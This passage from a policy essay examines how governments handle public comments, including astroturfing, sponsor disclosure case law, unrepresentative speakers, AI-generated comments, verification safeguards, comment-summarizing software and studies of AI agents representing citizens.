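Halpern describes a 2012 hearing in Chicago on limits to carbon pollution, where several people had secretly received $50 and lunch to attend in T-shirts supporting the coal industry. If they had disclosed who paid them and how much, officials would have known to give their support very little weight.

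Disclosure wouldn't have given anyone else the money to bring a crowd, though. A council could know who paid for every letter and still hear nothing from people whom nobody paid to organize. That is a serious limitation of disclosure, but discounting sponsored comments wouldn't fix it, and would also hurt a charity that pays for a bus so that people without cars can attend. It would be better for officials to seek out the people they haven't heard from.

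Forcing sponsors to identify themselves can also silence people who have good reason to be afraid. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the NAACP's membership list because forced disclosure would interfere with members' freedom to associate. Members whose names had come out before had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence.

The speaker in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) was much less vulnerable. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. Some were in the name of "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she wrote them herself and had little help handing them out. That comes close to inventing supporters, but the Court held that the First Amendment protected her anonymity.

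In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The majority found that the state's need for the names didn't justify collecting so many. California had collected them from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation.

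The right to petition the government gives even deceptive campaigns some protection. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against trucking companies, and the firm made its material look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, partly because reading the law differently would have raised questions about the right to petition.

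The Supreme Court has still upheld some disclosure laws. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to report their funding, and read the law as covering pressure on Congress through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporate spending on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld rules on disclosing who paid for political advertising.

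So a law that makes a company report a $500,000 letter campaign is much more likely to survive in court than one that makes every letter writer list their memberships. A legislature could also exempt groups whose supporters face reprisals. How the Court would treat a disclosure rule for agency comments is uncertain, because its main cases concern elections, lobbying of legislators and charities.

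An agency can avoid most of these legal problems by asking for disclosure without requiring it. For example, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed limits on silica dust, it asked commenters to disclose financial conflicts of interest. However, commenters with the most to hide can ignore a voluntary request.

### People who comment are not a sample

1. Comments show what the people affected want only if commenters resemble them, or if officials can correct for the differences.
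2. Commenters differ from the people affected, often in ways officials can't measure.
3. So officials shouldn't infer from the balance of comments what the people affected want.

The best-known evidence comes from local meetings about housing. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings held from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston to identify everyone who spoke about a project with more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to voter records.

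| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

Voter records don't show who rents, so the researchers checked property records for 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters were 39% of the town's population but only 22% of the speakers.

The speakers' opinions seem to have been even less typical. About 63% of the comments opposed the housing and fewer than 15% supported it, but in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places chose to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. People can support such a law and still dislike a particular building next door, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

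A better mix of ages and sexes might not have helped, because neither age nor sex reliably predicted whether a speaker would oppose a project. Einstein and colleagues think incentives matter more. Neighbors bear the traffic and noise of a new building, while its benefits are spread among many people, including future tenants who may now live in another town.

Boards listened to the speakers anyway. In Cambridge, a developer proposed turning a disused warehouse into four homes. After hearing from neighbors, board members suggested two studies. Three months later the developer came back with both studies and a plan for three homes and more parking.

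In a much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) found similar differences in California. They transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About 62% of the speakers were white and not Hispanic, compared with 46% of other registered voters. Only about one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. When cities stopped letting people speak by phone or video, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Remote access is therefore worth having, but it probably won't make the speakers representative.

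One objection is that a hearing isn't supposed to be a survey, so it would be strange to complain that people about to lose their jobs were overrepresented among the speakers. Einstein and colleagues share this doubt. They call it "normatively murkier" whether anything is wrong when the people most affected speak most, and they recall that cities once let developers build with little regard for the neighbors.

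Unrepresentative speakers can also raise other people's concerns. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, gave 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle an AI tool for finding and reading comments made to their councils. The share of residents who agreed that commenters advocate for issues the residents themselves care about rose from 49% before using the tool to 62% afterward. The study is small, and two people can care about the same issue but want opposite things. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and longtime residents on housing. That suggests many people accept the imbalance, but it doesn't make it fair to renters.

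Officials can accept that intensity matters without assuming that the crowd represents the public. They can learn from a speaker's experience and give extra weight to a serious loss, but they can't assume that everyone facing a serious loss came. The families who would have rented the fourth home in Cambridge had as much at stake as the neighbors, but nobody, including the families, knew who they were.

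### A city council votes on an AI ordinance

In a hypothetical city, a food delivery company uses AI to detect fraud by its couriers and suspend them automatically. A proposed ordinance would require a person to review each suspension before it takes effect and require the company to publish the software's accuracy every year.

The company tells customers through its app that the ordinance will raise fees, and 3,000 of them send the company's letter opposing the ordinance. At the hearing, 40 members of a couriers' union speak in favor. An engineer files a technical brief without saying whether anyone paid for it.

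The brief points out that the accuracy figure could be useless. Suppose the city has 10,000 couriers, 50 of whom commit fraud. The software suspends 45 of them, along with 95 honest couriers. It classifies 9,900 couriers correctly, so the company can truthfully report 99% accuracy, although about two-thirds of the suspended couriers did nothing wrong. The engineer suggests publishing the share of suspensions that reviewers overturn.

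The council should fix the accuracy clause, even though only one person raised the problem. It should also ask the company to show how much fees would rise, because 3,000 copies of that claim are no better supported than one. Customers' preferences do matter in deciding how much they should pay to protect couriers from wrongful suspension, because that is a value judgment. The letters show that some customers dislike higher fees, but not what increase they would accept to prevent unfair suspensions, because the app never mentioned suspensions.

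Organizing is legitimate, so the council shouldn't dismiss the letters because a company prompted them, or the speakers because a union did. It should ask the company and the union how many people each contacted. If the company contacted 300,000 customers and the union contacted 800 couriers, 1% of the customers wrote and 5% of the couriers came. The couriers probably care more, since they came in person. Neither figure shows what most customers or couriers think.

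**It is wrong to hide who is behind a comment.** The company and the union were both open about their role, so the council can take their interests into account. It should ask the engineer who paid for the brief. Even if a rival delivery company paid, the arithmetic is still correct and the clause still needs fixing. But the council should then be warier of any prediction in the brief that human review will be cheap, since that is harder to check. If the engineer won't answer, the council can consider the refusal without trying to force a reply.

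**Commenters are not a representative sample.** The council shouldn't compare the number of letters (3,000) with the number of speeches (40), or treat either group as typical. It should look for couriers whom the software has suspended, including those outside the union. They know most about the problem, but some may have found other work and never heard about the hearing. A random sample of suspension records would also show how often the software suspends couriers by mistake.

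The arguments differ most on how the 3,000 letters should affect the final vote. If comments are only evidence for a reasoned decision, the number of letters should make no difference once the council has examined the claim about fees. If constituents' preferences count as well, the number is a reason to find out what customers would pay. An elected council should probably do that, but rejecting the review requirement because of the letters alone would be a mistake. If the records show that the software often suspends honest couriers and the extra cost is a few cents an order, the council has good reason to pass the ordinance despite the letters. If wrongful suspensions are rare and review is expensive, the customers have a much better case, however many of them wrote.

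## Safeguards for public comment on AI

The city council in the delivery example knew who had organized the letters and speeches, and could ask how many people each side had contacted. Officials often don't have either piece of information. They may also not know whether the people named on the comments agreed to them, or what everyone else thinks. Each safeguard below helps with some of these problems, but a few make another worse.

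### What the Administrative Conference recommended

The fullest official advice dates from June 2021, a month after New York's attorney general reported on the fake net neutrality comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States adopted 17 recommendations, none of them binding. The main ones were:

- For mass comments, agencies could invite organizers to submit one comment with many signatures. They could post a single example of identical comments, but should count every copy in the total and explain how people can check that theirs arrived.
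- For computer-generated comments, agencies should flag or separate any they can identify, and disclose in the final rule if they relied on one.
- For malattributed comments, agencies should let people report a comment filed in their name, even after the deadline, and ask for its removal or for their name to come off it.

Two senior fellows of the Conference filed opposing statements. Richard Pierce wanted the Conference to consider discouraging mass comments because he thought they made it harder for agencies and courts to find the evidence. Nina Mendelson wanted agencies to deal with false names directly and to respond to large numbers of real people by teaching them to write useful comments.

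### Disclosing the sponsor

The Conference's recommendations don't mention sponsors. A disclosure rule could have commenters state on the form who drafted the text and whether they received anything for sending it. It could also make the organizer file one statement listing its client, its spending and the number of people it contacted. The organizer's statement would be more useful, since someone who pressed a button in an app may not know who paid for the campaign.

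Disclosure addresses hidden funding, and knowing how many people a sponsor contacted would help officials interpret a large number of letters. Disclosure does little to stop a sponsor who is willing to lie, unless someone can inspect the records and impose a penalty. It can also expose supporters to reprisals, so there is good reason to set a spending threshold and ask for the names of sponsors, not members. Governments have adopted only parts of this approach, such as New Orleans' comment card and the registers of grassroots lobbying in San Francisco and Washington State.

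Federal agencies once had a weak disclosure requirement for bulk comments. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, built a tool that let organizations file comments in bulk for other people. To use it, an organization had to give its name, address and tax number and certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the comments came from real people. GSA learned who was filing but not who was paying, since a consultant could register its own firm.

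GSA disabled the comment tool for outside groups in August 2025, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Its online instructions still described how to sign up. But *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) told users of the campaign software EveryAction that Regulations.gov no longer accepted automatic submissions. Supporters now copy a prewritten comment, follow a link to the site and paste the comment in themselves.

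The extra steps make each comment slightly better evidence that somebody meant to send it, but the agency no longer has a registered organizer to contact if something looks wrong. Skerry argues in *No Comment* that closing the tool gives corporations an advantage. She works for Public Citizen, which used the tool, but she is probably right that advocacy groups lost more than corporations did. Advocacy groups run most mass campaigns in federal dockets, while a company's lawyers can file their own comment as easily as before.

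### Checking that a commenter is human

A human check is meant to stop software from submitting comments automatically. Regulations.gov uses reCAPTCHA, a common test of whether a website's visitor is a person. It takes honest commenters a few seconds, but a person can pass it and then enter somebody else's name. An AI agent operating a web browser may also be able to pass it.

A check on a website doesn't screen comments sent by email. Southern California's air district received more than 20,000 messages by email, and it is considering human verification for all submissions, according to Planning Magazine.

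A stricter safeguard would be to check commenters' identities, for example by asking for a driver's license or mailing a code to their homes. This would stop many forgeries and much repeat commenting under different names. It would also deter a warehouse worker who wants to describe how her employer's software tracks her, or an immigrant who objects to an agency sharing data with the police. Such people may have the most to tell an agency about AI. Some people also have no license or settled address, so the check could make commenters even less typical of the public.

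Local officials could ask commenters for only a ZIP code, which is less intrusive but easy for anyone with a mailing list to fake. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies could verify people and then let them comment anonymously. A separate office could do the checking and tell the agency only that the commenter is a local resident who hasn't commented before. That office would still hold a list of names that could leak, and nervous commenters would have to trust it.

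### Writing back to the named sender

The most direct test of consent is to message the person named on a comment and ask whether they sent it. When Southern California's air district tried this on a small sample, only five people replied, too few to estimate how common forgery was.

A message sent the moment a comment arrives would probably get more replies, because a real sender would still be at the computer. Regulations.gov can already email a receipt, but GSA's instructions for bulk filers made the receipt optional. A forger could decline it or enter an address he controlled.

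The agency also has to decide what to do with comments whose senders don't confirm them. Suppose it receives 800 genuine comments and 200 forged ones. Half of the genuine senders confirm, and nobody confirms a forgery. If the agency discards every unconfirmed comment, it removes all 200 forgeries but also 400 genuine comments, many of them from people who were busy or wary of links in emails.

It would do better to keep every comment, mark the confirmed ones, and phone or write to a random sample of the rest.

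### Grouping near-identical comments

Grouping software helps with volume. Spangher and colleagues used a standard method called MinHash to build their collection of federal comments. Methods of this kind split each comment into short, overlapping runs of words and measure how many runs two comments share:

overlap = runs in both comments ÷ different runs in either comment.

If two comments have 200 runs each and share 180, they contain 220 different runs between them, and the overlap is 180 ÷ 220, or 82%. MinHash estimates this overlap from a short numerical fingerprint of each comment, which makes it practical to search millions of comments. Comments whose overlap is above a chosen cutoff go into one group.

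A lawyer can then read one copy, plus whatever individual senders added. One sender may add a sentence to the form letter about an AI system that denied their insurance claim, and that sentence may contain the only new fact in 10,000 letters. The Conference recommended software that can pick out such additions. If the cutoff is too low and staff read only one example, they will miss the added sentence.

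Federal agencies have for years grouped comments that share wording, but this works badly when AI rewords each letter. A language model can group comments by meaning instead, though it will also group those from strangers who happen to have the same complaint. The agency can reasonably give all the comments in a group one answer, but it can't conclude from the grouping that somebody organized the commenters.

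### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of these practices into duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) contains the version that a House committee approved in July. Agencies would have to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment
- label the public copies of mass comments, where they can reasonably identify them
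- publish a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments

The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and agencies would have a year to adopt their policies. Within two years, the Government Accountability Office would have to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how to identify them.

The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software. It is unclear whether this includes a comment that a chatbot writes from three facts a nurse gives it about her hospital. The bill doesn't direct agencies to ignore computer-generated comments, and it expressly leaves unchanged how they consider mass comments.

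The bill's biggest gaps are that it would not require organizers to disclose who paid them or agencies to ask named senders whether they consented. It also covers only comments submitted under section 553, so it apparently would not have applied to the request for information on the AI Action Plan.

An earlier version passed the House by voice vote in May 2024. It reached the Senate's calendar that December, according to FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), and died when that Congress ended. The 2026 version has been more partisan. Legis1 reported that the committee approved it 24 to 19, with only Republicans in favor and only Democrats against. As of August 2026, that was the last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

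### California's SB 1159

California already has a law, SB 1159, which passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws.

SB 1159 excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. It also bans knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a real person took part. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) includes no penalty for breaking that rule.

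Under the bill, people may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The bill's author agreed to add this after a committee pointed out that some people with disabilities rely on such tools. A company could probably still use AI to draft letters for 20,000 customers, provided each customer approved one.

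The law may not change much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill, pointed out that no government agency treated AI systems as people. The new ban also covers only deception that uses AI. CiviClick denies using AI in its campaign against the gas heater rules. If that is true, a ban like this one would not cover any forged emails in the campaign, although other laws might.

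Officials will also struggle to tell whether AI wrote a comment. SB 1159 lets them use the free detection tools that another state law requires large AI companies to provide. But the committee's analysis describes those tools as detecting AI-made audio, images and video, so they may not help with emailed comments.

Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. It argued that avoiding this mistake might require officials to interrogate people about how they wrote their comments. Oakland Privacy noted that California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias, which is hard to reconcile with proving that they exist.

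### Software that reads comments for agencies

Agencies also use AI to read the comments they receive. The software typically converts each file to text, removes duplicates, sorts the comments by topic or by the part of the proposal they address, and summarizes each group. Some tools also estimate whether a comment is favorable.

Agencies have used AI on large sets of comments for years, said Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Working mostly from 2024 sources, Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report using it, including the Office of Head Start, which applied language models to comments on a 2024 proposal. The number is probably higher now. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking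 Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool and that several other agencies are using or testing AI for comments. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) lists the office's own tool for grouping comments and other text by theme.

Some agency staff use AI informally to analyze public comments. Erickson (2026) describes staff pasting comments into a chatbot, asking for the main themes and comparing the answer with their own analysis. The staff worried about the lack of agency guidance, about staying accountable for the result and about losing their skill at writing and critical thinking.

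The software Spangher and colleagues built for their research got usable text from only about 71% of the comments they collected, because some files were unreachable or unreadable. In matching comments to provisions and agency responses, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies, on a scale where 1 means it found every true match and no false ones. It scored below 0.1 at six others, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates driverless cars. Those low scores are unreliable because the six agencies had very few true matches to test on. Still, an agency can't assume that a tool that works elsewhere will work on its own comments.

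The final system did much better, recovering 88% of the matches that another researcher had found from the FCC's own citations in the net neutrality proceeding. An agency might still lose a lawsuit over one of the comments in the 12% that the system missed, even though 88% would be impressive in a research project.

Suppose 20 out of 20,000 comments raise a point that the agency must answer, each in a different way. A tool has a 95% chance of finding each one and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff then have about 420 comments to read instead of 20,000, but the chance that the tool misses at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

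Spot checks won't help much. If the tool misses one comment and staff read a random 500 of the roughly 19,600 it set aside, they have less than a 3% chance of finding that comment. It would be safer to have people read every long or technical comment and to run the rest through a second tool that works differently.

Outsiders can't look for such errors unless they know that an agency used AI. Governing for Impact, a policy group, asked the federal personnel office to disclose whether and how it used AI on a proposed rule, according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Disclosure takes an agency little effort, though it would give the rule's opponents something to challenge in court.

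### Can a model anticipate what people will say?

In November 2026, Spangher and colleagues tested whether language models could tell an agency how the public will react to a rule, using a benchmark built from their collection. They gave five models proposed rules from 558 dockets and asked, in effect, how each rule should change. Other models then compared the answers with 43,371 claims that real commenters had made. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

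| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Models' claims that a real commenter also made | 18–30% | |
| Models' writing-style features that a real commenter also used | 65–80% | |
| Share of a proposal's provisions discussed | 78–99% | 46% |
| Claims opposing the proposal | 5% (GPT-5 mini) | 30% |
| Claims about procedure | 60% (GPT-5 mini) | 16% |
| Claims from personal experience | 0.8% (GPT-5 mini) | 5.8% |

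The models' comments sounded like people's but mostly made different points. They covered the whole proposal, whereas people concentrated on the parts that affected them.

When a model and a person commented on the same issue, most models' positions matched those of government or industry commenters most often and those of labor unions least often. GPT-5's positions matched industry's 68% of the time and unions' 61%, a fairly small gap. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups, but the difference was smaller than it was for the models. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its position more than its arguments, and it still did not identify the issues unions wanted to raise.

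Spangher and colleagues warn that a tool that summarizes comments could have the same bias toward procedure and give an agency only what a typical lawyer would have said. The worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A summarizing tool works from the real comments, and GPT-5 did somewhat better when the researchers gave it evidence from comments on other rules. An agency could test for the bias by checking whether the summaries of union and individual comments keep the accounts of personal experience.

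### Surveys and citizens' assemblies

To hear from people who don't send comments, officials have to choose whom to ask, because even better handling of comments gives them no information about those people.

A company can't change the result of a random-sample survey by mobilizing its customers. But a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public, and getting that approval can take months.

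Surveys are least reliable for small groups. If couriers make up 1% of a city's adults, a survey of 1,000 people will reach about ten of them, and an estimate from ten people could easily be off by 30 percentage points. A council considering rules on software that suspends couriers would need a separate sample of couriers. Many respondents will also have no settled opinion on a technical question about AI, so small changes in wording could change their answers.

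A citizens' assembly uses a smaller group and gives it more time. Organizers invite people at random, then choose from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question over several days and make recommendations.

Random invitations don't remove self-selection entirely. If 10,000 invitations bring 400 acceptances and organizers choose 100 people, the group can match the city exactly on age and income and still contain too many people who enjoy meetings. Paying members and providing childcare would help. Companies could also gain influence by supplying the experts. Organizers can reduce that risk by publishing the briefing materials and letting critics choose some of the speakers.

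In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalizing abortion, and about two-thirds of voters supported the change in a referendum the next year. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents in 2024 to discuss AI. An assembly is too expensive to hold for most rules, and officials can usually ignore its advice. It makes the most sense for a value judgment that affects many people, such as how much risk from driverless cars a city should accept in return for better transport.

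### Simulated representatives

Few people have several days to spend on AI policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tests whether an AI agent could take part on people's behalf. The agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

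In the first version, agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions and agreed on a written policy at the earliest possible point every time. Real people rarely agree so quickly, so the researchers instead had the agents divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, where more for one meant less for another.

They then measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated person wanted. For example, suppose someone wants shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

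In almost 6,000 discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Agents based on Claude had the most influence and those based on Mistral the least. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would have an advantage. A company could also offer its customers agents that it had tuned to have more influence.

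The third experiment involved 746 real people, recruited online to match the US population on age, sex, race and party. Each tried three methods, in random order:

- joining a discussion with four AI agents
- sending an agent to a discussion with other agents
- giving an interview to a single AI that wrote the budget alone

Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. Anthis and colleagues emphasize that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, based on a questionnaire given after each method. By the study's effect sizes, agents closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the three methods directly, and only 40% in ratings taken during the process. Participants rated agents almost as fair as taking part themselves.

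None of the participants discussed the budget with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with an assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. Most felt their agent had represented them accurately, but one participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

One objection to simulating participants is that people who take part themselves can hear something unexpected, change their minds, refuse a compromise that their agent would accept, or raise something the interviewer never asked about. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent took their place, so they learned from both, but slightly more by taking part themselves.

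One defense of AI agents in public comment is that most people don't take part at all, and that people already send lawyers and union officials to speak for them. This is a good defense of an agent that has interviewed a real person, especially if the person can correct it before the decision. It doesn't work for an agent built only from a description such as "retired bus driver, 67, Ohio", because nobody has chosen that agent or can dismiss it, and DOCKET's results suggest it may miss concerns that real bus drivers would raise. An official could use such agents to find weaknesses in a draft, but shouldn't count them as members of the public.

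Anthis and colleagues also recommend using agents to extend human input rather than replace it. For now, the evidence supports small trials alongside ordinary public comment.

### What each safeguard can fix

| Safeguard | Problems it can reduce | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure | Hidden funding; one campaign that looks like many separate voices | False names; sponsors who lie; unequal money; unrepresentative commenters |
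| Human check | Automated floods of comments through a website | Forgeries that a person enters; email; hidden sponsors |
| Identity check | False names; repeat commenters | Hidden sponsors; unrepresentative commenters, which it may make worse |
| Confirmation message | Comments sent without consent | Forgeries with a false email address; hidden sponsors and rewards |
| Grouping by wording | Large numbers of copies | Reworded campaigns; false names; hidden sponsors |
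| AI sorting and summaries | More comments than staff can read, even with varied wording | False names; hidden sponsors; rare but important points, which it may miss |
| Random-sample survey | Opinions only from people who turn up | Problems nobody asked about; small groups, unless sampled separately |
| Citizens' assembly | Opinions only from people who turn up; quick, uninformed answers | Self-selection among those invited; biased briefings; officials who ignore the result |
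| Simulated representatives | Lack of time or technical knowledge | Unequal influence between agents; manipulation; the absence of the people themselves |
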